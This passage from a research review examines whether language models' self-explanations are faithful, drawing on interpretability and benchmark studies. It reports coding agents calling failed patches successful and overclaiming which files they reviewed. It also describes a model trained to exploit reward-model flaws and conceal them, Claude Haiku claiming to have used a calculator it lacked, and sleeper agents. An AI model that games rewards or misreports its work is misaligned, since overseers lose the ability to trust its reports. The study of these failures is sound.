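The predictors are also a weak point. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the output of text classifiers. They balanced the cases so that the classifier was wrong in half, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, predictors that saw only the task description and the class names scored above 70%, and explanations changed their predictions little. The predictors were apparently solving the task themselves and making many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

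Poché and colleagues then hid the class names behind labels such as "Class_1". The best-scoring explanation was one that just named the class, for example "surgeon". It revealed what the label stood for but not how the classifier worked. An NSG subtracts the predictor's score without the explanation, which removes part of this problem. But it will be too low if the predictor fails to use a good explanation.

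### A model's own explanation against another model's

Any sensible explanation might help predict what a model will do, even one written by a different model. To check this, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations | Advantage in points |
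|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, a model's own explanations helped predict its behavior more than explanations borrowed from other models, even stronger ones. But the borrowed explanations still produced 88 to 95% of the gain. Most of the predictive value therefore comes from reasons that another capable model would also suggest for the same answer.

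Only the small remaining advantage could reflect self-knowledge, and it has several possible sources. A reasoning model can draw on a chain of thought that the other models never saw. This can't fully explain the advantage, because the Gemma 3 models don't reason before answering and still had one, though it was the smallest. On the forum, Mayne, Kang and colleagues add that models may have learnt facts about themselves during training without being able to inspect their own decisions.

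Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for such an advantage in behaviour that arose in realistic conversations, and found none. One of their cases concerns a JavaScript function:

```javascript
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma 3 27B said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9. It returns values from 2 to 11, because the code draws from ten possibilities and then adds the second number. When the parameters were named `a` and `b`, the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. The original names evidently misled it, and a developer who knows this can expect similar mistakes about other functions with misleading names.

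An investigating model found thousands of cases of unexpected behaviour and tested 5 to 15 edits to each prompt. Karvonen and colleagues turned the results into yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would change the behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on questions about themselves and on questions about each other. When trained on questions about the other model, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

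This makes it risky to read the table as proof that models can look inside themselves. It doesn't flatly contradict the table, because the two models were small and predicted the effect of a specified edit rather than writing an explanation. An advantage of a few points might also disappear once both models have trained on the same evidence.

### Asking a model what would change its answer

A more direct approach is to ask the model for the counterfactual. Suppose a model predicts that a man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease, and a clinician asks what would have led it to predict low risk. The model might reply that a pressure of 110 would have done so. Anyone can check the reply by giving the model the changed case in a fresh conversation.

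Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, scored models' counterfactual explanations on two properties. A counterfactual is valid if it changes the model's answer, and minimal if no smaller change would have done so. To find the smallest change, the researchers needed the model's answer to every possible input, so they built tiny datasets. One asked whether a person earned more than $50,000, given only an age from 17 to 96 and one of 24 levels of education. Each model answered all 1,920 combinations.

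When the researchers put no limit on the size of the change, models nearly always gave valid counterfactuals, but the changes were far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 gave a valid counterfactual every time. But when asked how a house would have to differ for it to predict a price above $1.5 million, it named the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases, which reveals almost nothing about the point at which its prediction changes. When asked for the smallest change that would work, models often made changes that were too small. Average validity on the income questions fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and datasets, they found the exact minimum only 14.9% of the time.

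The wording of the question doesn't explain these failures. When the researchers reworded it 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of the model's invalid counterfactuals failed under every wording. Difficulty with the arithmetic doesn't explain the stronger models' failures either, since o3 always picked the closest of four candidates in a separate test.

The model doesn't seem to try to predict its own behavior. The researchers found no explicit attempt in 30 chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 70B. The model often wrote as if the decision belonged to another system that it couldn't examine. Explicit instructions to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

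A counterfactual explanation can look better without being more faithful. When *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* guided models with rationales, the models made smaller edits that were closer to what people would choose, but those edits changed the models' answers less often.

These findings are compatible with the positive NSG results, and Harry Mayne is the first author of both studies. An explanation can help a predictor by identifying which features matter and in which direction, but a minimal counterfactual also requires the exact point at which the answer changes. If a model attributes a diagnosis to high blood pressure, a predictor can reasonably guess that a much lower reading would change it, even if the model would wrongly put the threshold at 125 instead of 110. The NSG study also grouped numbers into ranges, so precise thresholds rarely mattered,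 and it counted any improvement over the baseline.

An agent's explanation of its code can also be correct without helping predict what the agent would do in other cases. For example, the agent may be right that it chose a simple algorithm because the lists were short, but wrong about how long they would have to be for it to choose a different one.

### Explanations of bug fixes

Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of related cases to code in *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*. They collected 1,756 explanations from three systems that fix bugs with language models. Two annotators compared each explanation with the bug report, the tests and the developer's own fix, and a third helped settle disagreements. The annotators judged 69.3% of the explanations incorrect. The systems ran on CodeLlama 13B and GPT-4o, which are old models, so this figure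 is weak evidence about current agents.

One bug was in a Java function that returns a piece of text from a buffer. In one branch, the function returned the current segment without checking whether it was null. The system ReInFix explained this correctly and added the check. Another system, ThinkRepair, wrongly attributed the bug to the decision to return the segment at all. Its patch passed every available test but was incorrect.

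The researchers' detection method, MetaReJ, works like an oral examination in which the model has to defend its fix:

1. It rewrites the buggy function in several ways. Some rewrites keep the bug, for example by rearranging the conditions into nested blocks. Others change the program's behaviour, for example by replacing `>=` with `>`. The tests confirm which is which, because a version with the same bug should fail the same tests.
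2. It shows the model each rewritten function together with the original patch, and asks for an explanation of how to fix this version.
3. It asks the same model whether each new explanation also applies to the original function.

The answer should be yes for versions with the same bug and no for the others. In the buffer example, ThinkRepair's model was wrong in both cases, while ReInFix's was right in both. By default, MetaReJ uses five versions of each kind, counts "not sure" as half an error, and flags the original explanation as incorrect if more than half the answers are wrong.

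| System | Incorrect explanations | Precision | Recall | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkRepair | 87.5% | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| ReInFix | 57.1% | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| MORepair | 70.7% | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.39 |

Precision is the share of flagged explanations that are incorrect, and recall is the share of incorrect explanations that the method flags. The precision figures overstate how well the method detects incorrect explanations, because most of the explanations were incorrect. Flagging every ThinkRepair explanation would give a precision of 0.875. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) corrects for this imbalance, and is 0 for guesswork and 1 for perfect detection. MetaReJ's MCC scores are moderate, though clearly above 0.17, the highest that any existing method reached on any of the three systems.

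MetaReJ missed half of ReInFix's incorrect explanations. The most common reason for such misses was that the model's answers consistently supported its mistake. The method relies only on whether the answers are consistent, so it can't detect a misunderstanding of a bug that stays the same from one answer to the next.

"Incorrect" here means wrong about the bug or the fix. MetaReJ can therefore help a developer decide which fixes to distrust, but it doesn't show why the model wrote them.

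### Training models to explain themselves

If developers can score explanations automatically, they can also use the score as a reward. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted either a random word or a user's opinion into each question. For example, they might add "secretly" to "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report". The explanation earned a reward for mentioning the insertion if it changed the model's answer, and for leaving it out if it didn't.

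The researchers measured the result with phi-CCT, the correlation between influence and mention described earlier. For inserted random words, reinforcement learning raised it from close to zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. A simpler kind of training taught both models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. But they still didn't mention the influence in their explanations, so recognising an influence and disclosing it appear to be separate skills.

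The improvement carried over well to new datasets, with scores of up to 0.69, but hardly at all to new kinds of influence. After training on random words, Llama scored 0.18 on users' opinions, while Qwen showed no similar effect. Training on users' opinions didn't help with random words.

There are two reasons for caution about the gains. The researchers determined before training began which insertions were influential, so the models' answers may have shifted towards those labels even if the explanations did not improve. The paper also reports scores on users' opinions that are identical to three decimal places for both kinds of training. This may be a copying error, so the results for random words are safer to rely on.

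Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained a model by rewarding chains of thought that helped a second model predict the first model's answer to a changed question. The training raised the second model's score at detecting the influence of planted cues, such as a professor's opinion, by 35 points, but raised its accuracy at predicting answers to ordinary related questions by only 2 points. It did not help with cues that argued against an answer rather than for it.

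Varied training data may help. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on their yes-or-no questions about realistic behaviour, and the models improved on conversations from a new source and on planted hints, neither of which was in the training data. They came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same transcripts as an outsider, but did not clearly exceed it. Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. Those explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

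### Consistency, usefulness and causes

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that comparing a model's outputs measures only self-consistency, an objection that applies to nearly all of these results. They also ran existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, and the results varied widely from test to test. If all the tests measured faithfulness, their results should agree more often.

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, hides parts of the input to estimate how much each token contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. In the median example, the comment about sorting would contribute heavily to the code, while the explanation might depend mostly on the word "fast". CC-SHAP would detect this mismatch, but Parcalabescu and Frank describe CC-SHAP as another measure of consistency.

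Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that changing the input is a sound way to test explanations of language models. Removing a comma can change a model's answer, and a model may still predict the sentiment of a review after every emotional word is removed. They want researchers to ask whether explanations help people act well, as well as whether they are faithful, because acting on an unfaithful explanation is unsafe.

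Repeated sampling deals with much of the problem of sensitivity to wording. Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 responses for each version of a prompt and counted an edit as effective only if it changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points.

A harder problem is that an explanation can help predict what a model will do without giving the real cause. Suppose the agent in the median example had said it was following the style of the neighbouring files, when it was really following the comment. In most repositories the comments and the style agree, so the false explanation would still lead to good predictions.

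The best test uses cases in which the stated reason and the actual cause predict different outputs. For example, a model may attribute its code to a comment when neighbouring files actually determined it. If a researcher deletes the comment and leaves those files alone, the false explanation will predict the wrong code. An explanation that still predicts correctly in such cases has identified what affects the output, whatever internal process produced it. The NSG study only partly meets this standard because it took its cases from existing records instead of designing them to separate competing reasons.

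The reply also applies only to kinds of input that someone has tested. Parcalabescu and Frank mention sleeper agents, models that behave normally until a particular trigger appears. Such a model could explain itself consistently in thousands of test cases, and the tests would miss the trigger unless a researcher happened to include it.

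## Studies that compare explanations with the model's internal computation

Researchers with access to the inside of a model can also record what it computes as it answers and compare this with its explanation.

### Reading and changing activations

A language model passes every token through a stack of layers. At each token's position it keeps a vector of several thousand numbers, called activations, and each layer adds to these numbers. The final vector determines the probabilities for the next token. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the vector space, which is a pattern of numbers that appears when the concept is relevant.

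The simplest way to read a model's activations is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a fact from them, such as how many brackets are open at a given point in a program. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

Circuit tracing tries to show how a model uses the information it represents internally. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of the model that replaces its neurons with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. For each prompt, the team drew a graph of how the active features raised or lowered one another's activity as the model computed the next token.

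Because the copy is only approximate, a graph is a hypothesis, which the team tested by changing activations in the original model. Two ways to change activations are steering, which adds a vector for a concept, and patching, which replaces some activations with those from another run. In one example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which help produce the answer. When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

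### How a model adds 36 and 59

The same work contains the best-known mismatch between an explanation and a traced circuit. Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer as "near 92". Another finds the last digit with a feature that acts like an entry in a memorised addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95.

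When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They also traced how the model produced the 95 in that conversation and found the same features as before, so the chat format had not made it switch to the school method.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training strengthened whatever computation produced the right digits. The model learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, and people who explain addition usually describe carrying. Its explanation therefore describes a valid method for adding but misstates how the model reached its answer. A model's claim about its code, such as "I used quickselect for speed", could arise in the same way.

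The question "how did you get that?" is also a little ambiguous, since a teacher who asks it might only want a valid method. The model explained itself after answering, so the case doesn't cover a model that writes out the carrying before it answers.

The memorised addition entry seems to be a real working part of the model. It is also active when Haiku completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it helps predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the entry for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

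One case can't show how often explanations are wrong, or whether other models add like this. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add by manipulating it. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works with circular representations of numbers. Neither method resembles column addition, so an explanation that describes carrying digits would probably be false for those models too. But both methods differ from Haiku's, so it is risky to generalise from its circuit. Lindsey and colleagues also got satisfying insight from the tracing method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from those successes.

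### Reasoning backwards from a hint

The same method can distinguish written reasoning the model follows from reasoning it makes up. On a problem requiring the square root of 0.64, the graph showed Haiku computing the root of 64 and using the result. On another problem, Haiku needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

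The researchers then told Haiku that a person had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Haiku divided 4 by 5 internally and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to reach the new one. Different suggestions had no such effect on the square root problem. Working backward from the suggested answer is a mechanism for the behavior seen in the hint tests, which examined only inputs and outputs. The graphs couldn't show why Haiku used the hint, because the method does not trace why the model attends to one part of the text over another.

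Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and not to reveal this, so asking it for its reasons would be of little use. But a feature representing those flaws was active in all 100 short chats they tried, and in only one of 100 matching texts without the chat format. When asked for a poem, the model tended to add an unrequested verse about the poem. Suppressing the features related to the scoring flaws cut the probability of this from about 48% to 12%. However, Lindsey and colleagues knew about the hidden goal in advance, which made it much easier to find.

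### Whether a model notices a change to its activations

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, tests whether a model can detect a concept injected into its activations, a simpler task than describing a whole computation. Lindsey recorded a model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words to get a vector for bread. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its mind, added the vector to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

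With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the change from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, no production model reported one. The vectors also didn't make the model more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

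Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model why it wrote something. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the conversation as if the model had said it, then asked whether the model had meant to. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before that word, the model more often said it had meant the word and gave a reason why bread had come to mind. The model apparently uses its earlier activations to judge whether an output was its own. This supports the objection to Sarkar that such information is available to a model explaining itself, although the model made up the reason it gave.

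*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injection test on two large open-weight models with 821 concepts. Among coherent responses, Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, and Llama 3.1 405B detected up to 31.7%. Neither model gave a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time, and Llama at most 12.9%. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" in 74.8% of cases. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can tell that something is unusual without knowing what it is, and then guess.

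Their controls weaken even the claim about detection. At many layers, an injected model was as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. At a layer where the evidence for detection was stronger, injected Qwen still claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than either of these, so a general tendency to say yes does not seem to fully explain those reports.

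Singh and colleagues add a condition that leaves the model's activations unchanged and alters only the prompt, which tells the model that it is obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B could tell injected trials from normal ones, but they often reported an injection when only the prompt was strange. They couldn't reliably distinguish injections from altered prompts even when "the text was manipulated" was one of the available answers. Singh and colleagues argue that the models may just react to anything irregular. They compare this to a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number gets too large. Such a program could be accurate without containing any representation of its own state.

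*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the detection of injected vectors in Gemma 3 27B to two groups of features rather than a single threshold. One group promotes the default answer, "No". The other responds to injected vectors and suppresses the first group, which allows the model to answer "Yes". The model names the concept through largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which is consistent with the many wrong guesses.

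The ability to detect injections seems to come from the later stages of training. Before those stages, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo, reliable detection first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Some of the later training may also hide the ability, so low rates of self-report may understate what a model can detect. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

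*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) responds to Singh and colleagues by arguing that noticing an anomaly can count as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and isn't just a direct translation of it into words. Much of this dispute is about how strictly to define "introspection". For a developer reading a model's explanation of its code, the content of the report matters more, because a report only that something is unusual doesn't identify which comment led the model to sort a list.

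### Training a model to describe its own internals

Models may do better if they can learn from examples with known answers. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used interpretability methods to produce such answers, then trained models on three kinds of question:

- What sort of text activates a given feature?
- How will the output change if someone patches certain activations?
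- How will the answer change if someone removes a hint from the prompt?

They trained a copy of the target model and copies of other models on the same answers. If a model has privileged access to its own workings, its copy should learn to explain it better than copies of other models do. The target was Qwen3-8B for the questions about patching and hints. The table gives the share of answers that matched the true result exactly.

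| Model giving the explanation | Patched activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training made far more difference than the choice of model, but Qwen was still clearly better than Llama at explaining Qwen. In contrast, Karvonen and colleagues found that two models learned to predict each other's behaviour as well as their own. The questions may explain some of the difference between these findings. A copy of Qwen can largely predict how Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the multiple-choice question itself. This gives it an advantage over Llama even if it hasn't examined how Qwen reached its decision.

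The results on features suggest that the advantage depends on how similar the explaining model is to the target, and that they don't have to be the same model. A language model judged descriptions of Llama 3.1 8B's features on a 100-point scale. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2, the older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, and a version of Llama 3.1 trained to follow instructions scored 77.1. The less closely related Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 when the researchers first aligned its activations with the smaller model's. The close relatives probably did about as well as the copy because they encode information much as the target does.

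With only 0.8% of the feature examples, the Llama copy reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure. But the model can only be as faithful as the method that supplies its training answers. Descriptions of features are noisy, and the trained model's descriptions sometimes predicted a feature's activity better than the official labels did. Li and colleagues recommend checking self-descriptions against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. They train a copy and keep the target model fixed, so the explanations describe the model as it was before training.

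### When reasoning stops affecting the answer

Lanham and colleagues measured whether damaging a chain of thought changed the final answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use a finer measure. They take the raw scores that the model gives to possible next tokens and compute its margin, LD, which is how far the correct answer scores above the best alternative, scaled so that different models are comparable. Then they corrupt one step of the reasoning, delete all the steps after it, and compute the margin again:

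NLDD = 100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|

For example, if damaging the reasoning lowers the margin from 4 to 1, the normalized logit difference decay (NLDD) is 75, which means the answer depended heavily on the reasoning. If the margin rises from 4 to 6, the NLDD is −50, which means the model was more confident with the damaged reasoning than with the original.

Ye and colleagues tested three models, including DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which specialises in code. The tasks were matching brackets, logic puzzles and arithmetic word problems, and didn't include writing or explaining programs.

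| Task | DeepSeek-Coder's accuracy | NLDD | Most influential step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 47.2% | 9.5 | 11 of 12 |
| Logic | 100% | 84.3 | 16 of 16 |
| Arithmetic | 100% | 96.1 | 5 of 8 |

On logic and arithmetic, the code model's answers depended strongly on its reasoning. The general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B had a similar NLDD score on arithmetic but scored only 20.6 on logic. Gemma 2 9B solved 99% of the logic puzzles with an NLDD of −52.5. It apparently reached the answer without using its written steps, which then interfered with it. Specialising in code may make a model rely more on explicit logic, but one model from each family is too few to tell.

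Ye and colleagues conclude that reasoning stops mattering 70 to 85% of the way through, at what they call the reasoning horizon. The code model's results don't fit this, since its most influential step came 63% of the way through its reasoning on the arithmetic problems, 92% on the bracket problems and at the very end on the logic puzzles. Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that a late step may appear unimportant only because the earlier steps already contain enough to answer. These results are weak grounds for ignoring the end of an agent's reasoning, especially since each task had only 100 examples and the models are small and old.

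Their work also shows that a probe can detect information that the model fails to use in its answers. A probe on Gemma's activations read the depth of nested brackets with 82% accuracy, yet Gemma answered none of the bracket problems correctly.

### Tying explanations to a program checker

Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, found a similar gap in explanations of code. They trained small models to write an explanation of a program followed by short structured claims about it, such as its time complexity (how its running time grows with input size). A checker supplied the correct claims. During training, an added classifier predicted those claims from the average activations over the explanation, and they penalized the model when the classifier was wrong. They hoped that an explanation whose activations contain the right facts would also state them.

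The activations came to contain the facts. With twelve kinds of claim, the classifier was right 98.6% of the time, compared with 28.6% without the extra penalty. But the model's written explanations were still often wrong. For a selection sort, which repeatedly finds the smallest remaining element and moves it into place, the model's structured claims correctly gave a running time proportional to n², but its explanation described a program that adds up a list in a single pass, in time proportional to n. Across the reviewed examples, the explanations gave the right time complexity about 18% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing among the three options.

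The 18% figure is low partly because Ananthula and Kumarappan deliberately trained the models on code paired with mismatched explanations, which taught them to write explanations that didn't fit. It is therefore little evidence of how often ordinary models misdescribe code, and the models were also no larger than GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. The more useful result is that the penalty didn't improve the explanations, even when it was made 10,000 times stronger. The classifier learned to identify the facts within the first pass through the data, which left almost no error to penalise, and nothing rewarded the model for stating those facts in its explanations.

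In an experiment with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, researchers paired correct proofs with explanations saying they failed, and faulty proofs with explanations saying they worked. A classifier that read the activations over the explanation matched the explanation's verdict every time, and almost never matched whether the proof was correct. Another risk is that a monitor built this way could confirm what the explanation claims while missing that the proof is wrong.

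Ananthula and Kumarappan propose rewarding the generated text itself when a checker confirms it. This would suit descriptions of a program, but not explanations of why the model wrote it.

### Design choices in real software

No study yet seems to have examined a model's internal computation as it makes a design choice in real software. The closest evidence comes from short programs, arithmetic and logic puzzles, where researchers already know the right answer and can often guess what the model should compute.

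For the median function, a researcher could replace the model's activations over the comment "sort first, then index" with activations from a run with a neutral comment. A sharp fall in the probability of writing `sorted` would show that the comment influenced the choice, and at which layers. Tracing the circuit would be harder. Lindsey and colleagues' graphs take the model's attention as given, so they could not show why the model attended to the comment more than to the word "fast". Each graph also covers only one token. That might be enough for the choice of `sorted`, but an agent's decision to split a module in two takes place over thousands of tokens.

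Deleting the comment and rerunning the agent is easier than using internal methods and gives much the same result. Internal methods would be more useful when the cause isn't in the prompt, such as a habit from training of writing code to pass its tests. A researcher might be able to suppress that habit in the model's activations and see whether the code changes.

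## Benchmarks that check an agent's account against the code and the transcript

Researchers can check an agent's statements about its program or its own work without repeated runs or access to its activations. Two benchmarks published in 2026 do this on a large scale. ExplainBench compares explanations of bug fixes with what the fixed programs do, and OverclaimBench compares reports of file reviews with a record of the files the agent opened.

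### Answering questions from the explanation alone

*ExplainBench* tests an explanation in four steps:

1. An agent tries to fix a bug and explains its patch.
2. The researchers run the faulty program, the developers' own fix and the agent's patch, and write multiple-choice questions about the differences in behaviour.
3. A second language model answers the questions using only the agent's explanation.
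4. The explanation's score, from 0 to 1, rises with the share of correct answers.

Each question also has a "not enough information" option, which separates explanations that leave something out from those that lead the reader to a wrong answer.

Each question covers either the intended behaviour or the actual effect of the patch, in either the whole program or one place inside it. Suppose a program uses a function called `median` to report the typical delivery time of a shop's parcels. When the list has an even length, the function returns the larger of the two middle values, so parcels that took 4 and 10 days give 10 instead of 7. An agent's patch changes the wrong line, and the function now returns the smaller value, 4, but the agent writes that the function "now averages the two middle values".

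| Question type | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Global intent | For any two delivery times a and b, what should the program report? | (a + b) / 2 |
| Global effect | Does a test of that rule pass before the patch, and after it? | It fails both times |
| Local intent | What value should `median` return for 4 and 10? | 7 |
| Local effect | What value does it return after the patch? | 4 |

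A model that relied on this explanation would answer both questions about intent correctly and both questions about effect incorrectly, because the agent identified the bug but misdescribed its own patch.

Sina's *AI代码助手频繁"说谎"?* (2026), a Chinese news account of the paper, describes how the researchers built the questions. The global questions use property-based tests, which check a general rule on many generated inputs. The researchers hide the key part of the test and ask what belongs there for intent questions, and show the whole test and ask for its result for effect questions. For the local questions, they record the value of every variable as the program runs and look for the point where the faulty and corrected versions diverge. The local effect questions include the option that the patch changes nothing.

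GPT-5-mini answers the questions. The researchers chose a fairly weak model because a stronger one might work out the answers from its own knowledge, as Poché and colleagues' predictors did. To check its answers, two researchers answered 40 randomly chosen questions, and a third settled their disagreements. Agreement between the people and the model was 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

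### Fixing bugs and explaining fixes

The bugs come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects. According to Sina, the researchers could use 297 of them. They dropped 67 because recording the variables changed how the program behaved, and others because the recordings were too large, up to 70 gigabytes for a single test. They found no sign that these exclusions biased the results.

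They tested five agents: OpenHands, trae-agent, Lingxi, refact and mini-SWE-agent. Sina gives overall figures for three of them.

| Agent | Bugs fixed | Rank | Explanation score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trae-agent | 82% | 1 | 0.558 | 4 |
| OpenHands | 73% | 4 | 0.597 | 1 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 59% | 5 | 0.435 | 5 |

The two rankings differ, but the top four explanation scores are within 0.04 of each other, so I would give little weight to their order. The gap between these four and mini-SWE-agent is much larger, and mini-SWE-agent is also the worst at fixing bugs.

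Part of the gap may come from how the agents are set up. ITBear's *AI代码助手“说一套做一套”？* (2026), an unsigned Chinese news report, points out that OpenHands has to fill in a structured explanation when it submits its work. The tool trae-agent uses to finish a task has no field for an explanation, and mini-SWE-agent's instructions never mention one. This is only a plausible guess, because there are just five agents and they also differ in other ways. It would be easy to test by changing an agent's instructions and running the same agent again.

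The scores were higher for the whole program than for single places in it. OpenHands scored 0.723 on global intent and 0.353 on local intent. Low local scores don't necessarily mean that the explanations were false, because an agent can describe a fix truthfully without mentioning the value of an internal variable, and the second model then lacks the information it needs. Omission was the main problem in trae-agent's answers on global intent, where 32% of the questions failed for lack of information and only about 5% because the explanation was misleading.

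Questions about effects exposed the more serious problem of explanations that call a wrong patch correct. In one case, Lingxi changed a method that the test reproducing the bug never runs. The patch therefore could not affect the bug, but Lingxi described the problem as completely resolved with a robust, backward-compatible solution. In Sina's retelling, the agent also reported that 59 related tests had passed. That could well be true, since tests that already passed will usually still pass after an unrelated change.

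How often this happens is less certain. ITBear reports that agents wrongly claimed passing tests in 79.3% of the cases where the patch had failed, but later in the same article reports that agents presented 73% of failures as successes. At either rate, a developer would learn very little from an agent's claim that its patch works, since agents usually claim the same when it doesn't.

### An agent that audits the explanation

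The researchers also built an audit agent, which takes a finished explanation, runs more tests on the patch and revises the explanation based on the results. It improved the explanations of all five agents. ITBear reports gains of 56.1% for mini-SWE-agent on global intent and 12% for trae-agent on local effect, presumably relative to the earlier scores, at an average cost of five cents per audit.

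By the same account, 46% of the changes added a comparison of the program's behaviour before and after the patch, 26% stated what the patch did not change, and 5% described unusual inputs. These are mostly additions, so some of the gain probably came from telling the reader more, and a smaller part from removing false claims. The large improvement for mini-SWE-agent fits this, because it had not been asked for an explanation and had the most to add.

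The audit agent has evidence that the original agent lacked when it wrote the patch. Asking the original agent to reread its own explanation would only produce more text from the same information. But the audit can't supply what the original agent never recorded, such as why it preferred one fix to another.

### From the patch to the record of the work

An agent can describe its patch correctly and still misreport how it got there. A language model's summary of the transcript is not a reliable substitute for the agent's own report. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) reports that in 46% of cases, human raters disagreed outright that such a summary was faithful to the transcript, although they rated 73% of the same summaries positively for completeness. A pipeline that first turned the transcript into a structured list of steps did better on every criterion. The comparison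 covers only 26 pairs, but it fits a familiar pattern in which text is more plausible than faithful.

Human raters are slow and may miss a false claim in a transcript of several hundred tool calls. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, therefore chose a claim that a program can check, namely that the agent opened the files it was reviewing. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks, each ending in a one-page brief.

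| Task | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | Full card numbers stored and returned |
| Review of cloud infrastructure | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm whose response is switched off |
| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 4 | A batch request that checks permission for only the first account |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | An incorrect proof step |
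| Sprint planning from a backlog | 519 | 3 | A backup that reports success while failing |

The agents were asked to say how they had scoped the review, and nothing in the prompts pressured them to hide anything. Every proprietary model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, was large enough to hold all the files for a task, so the agents could have read everything.

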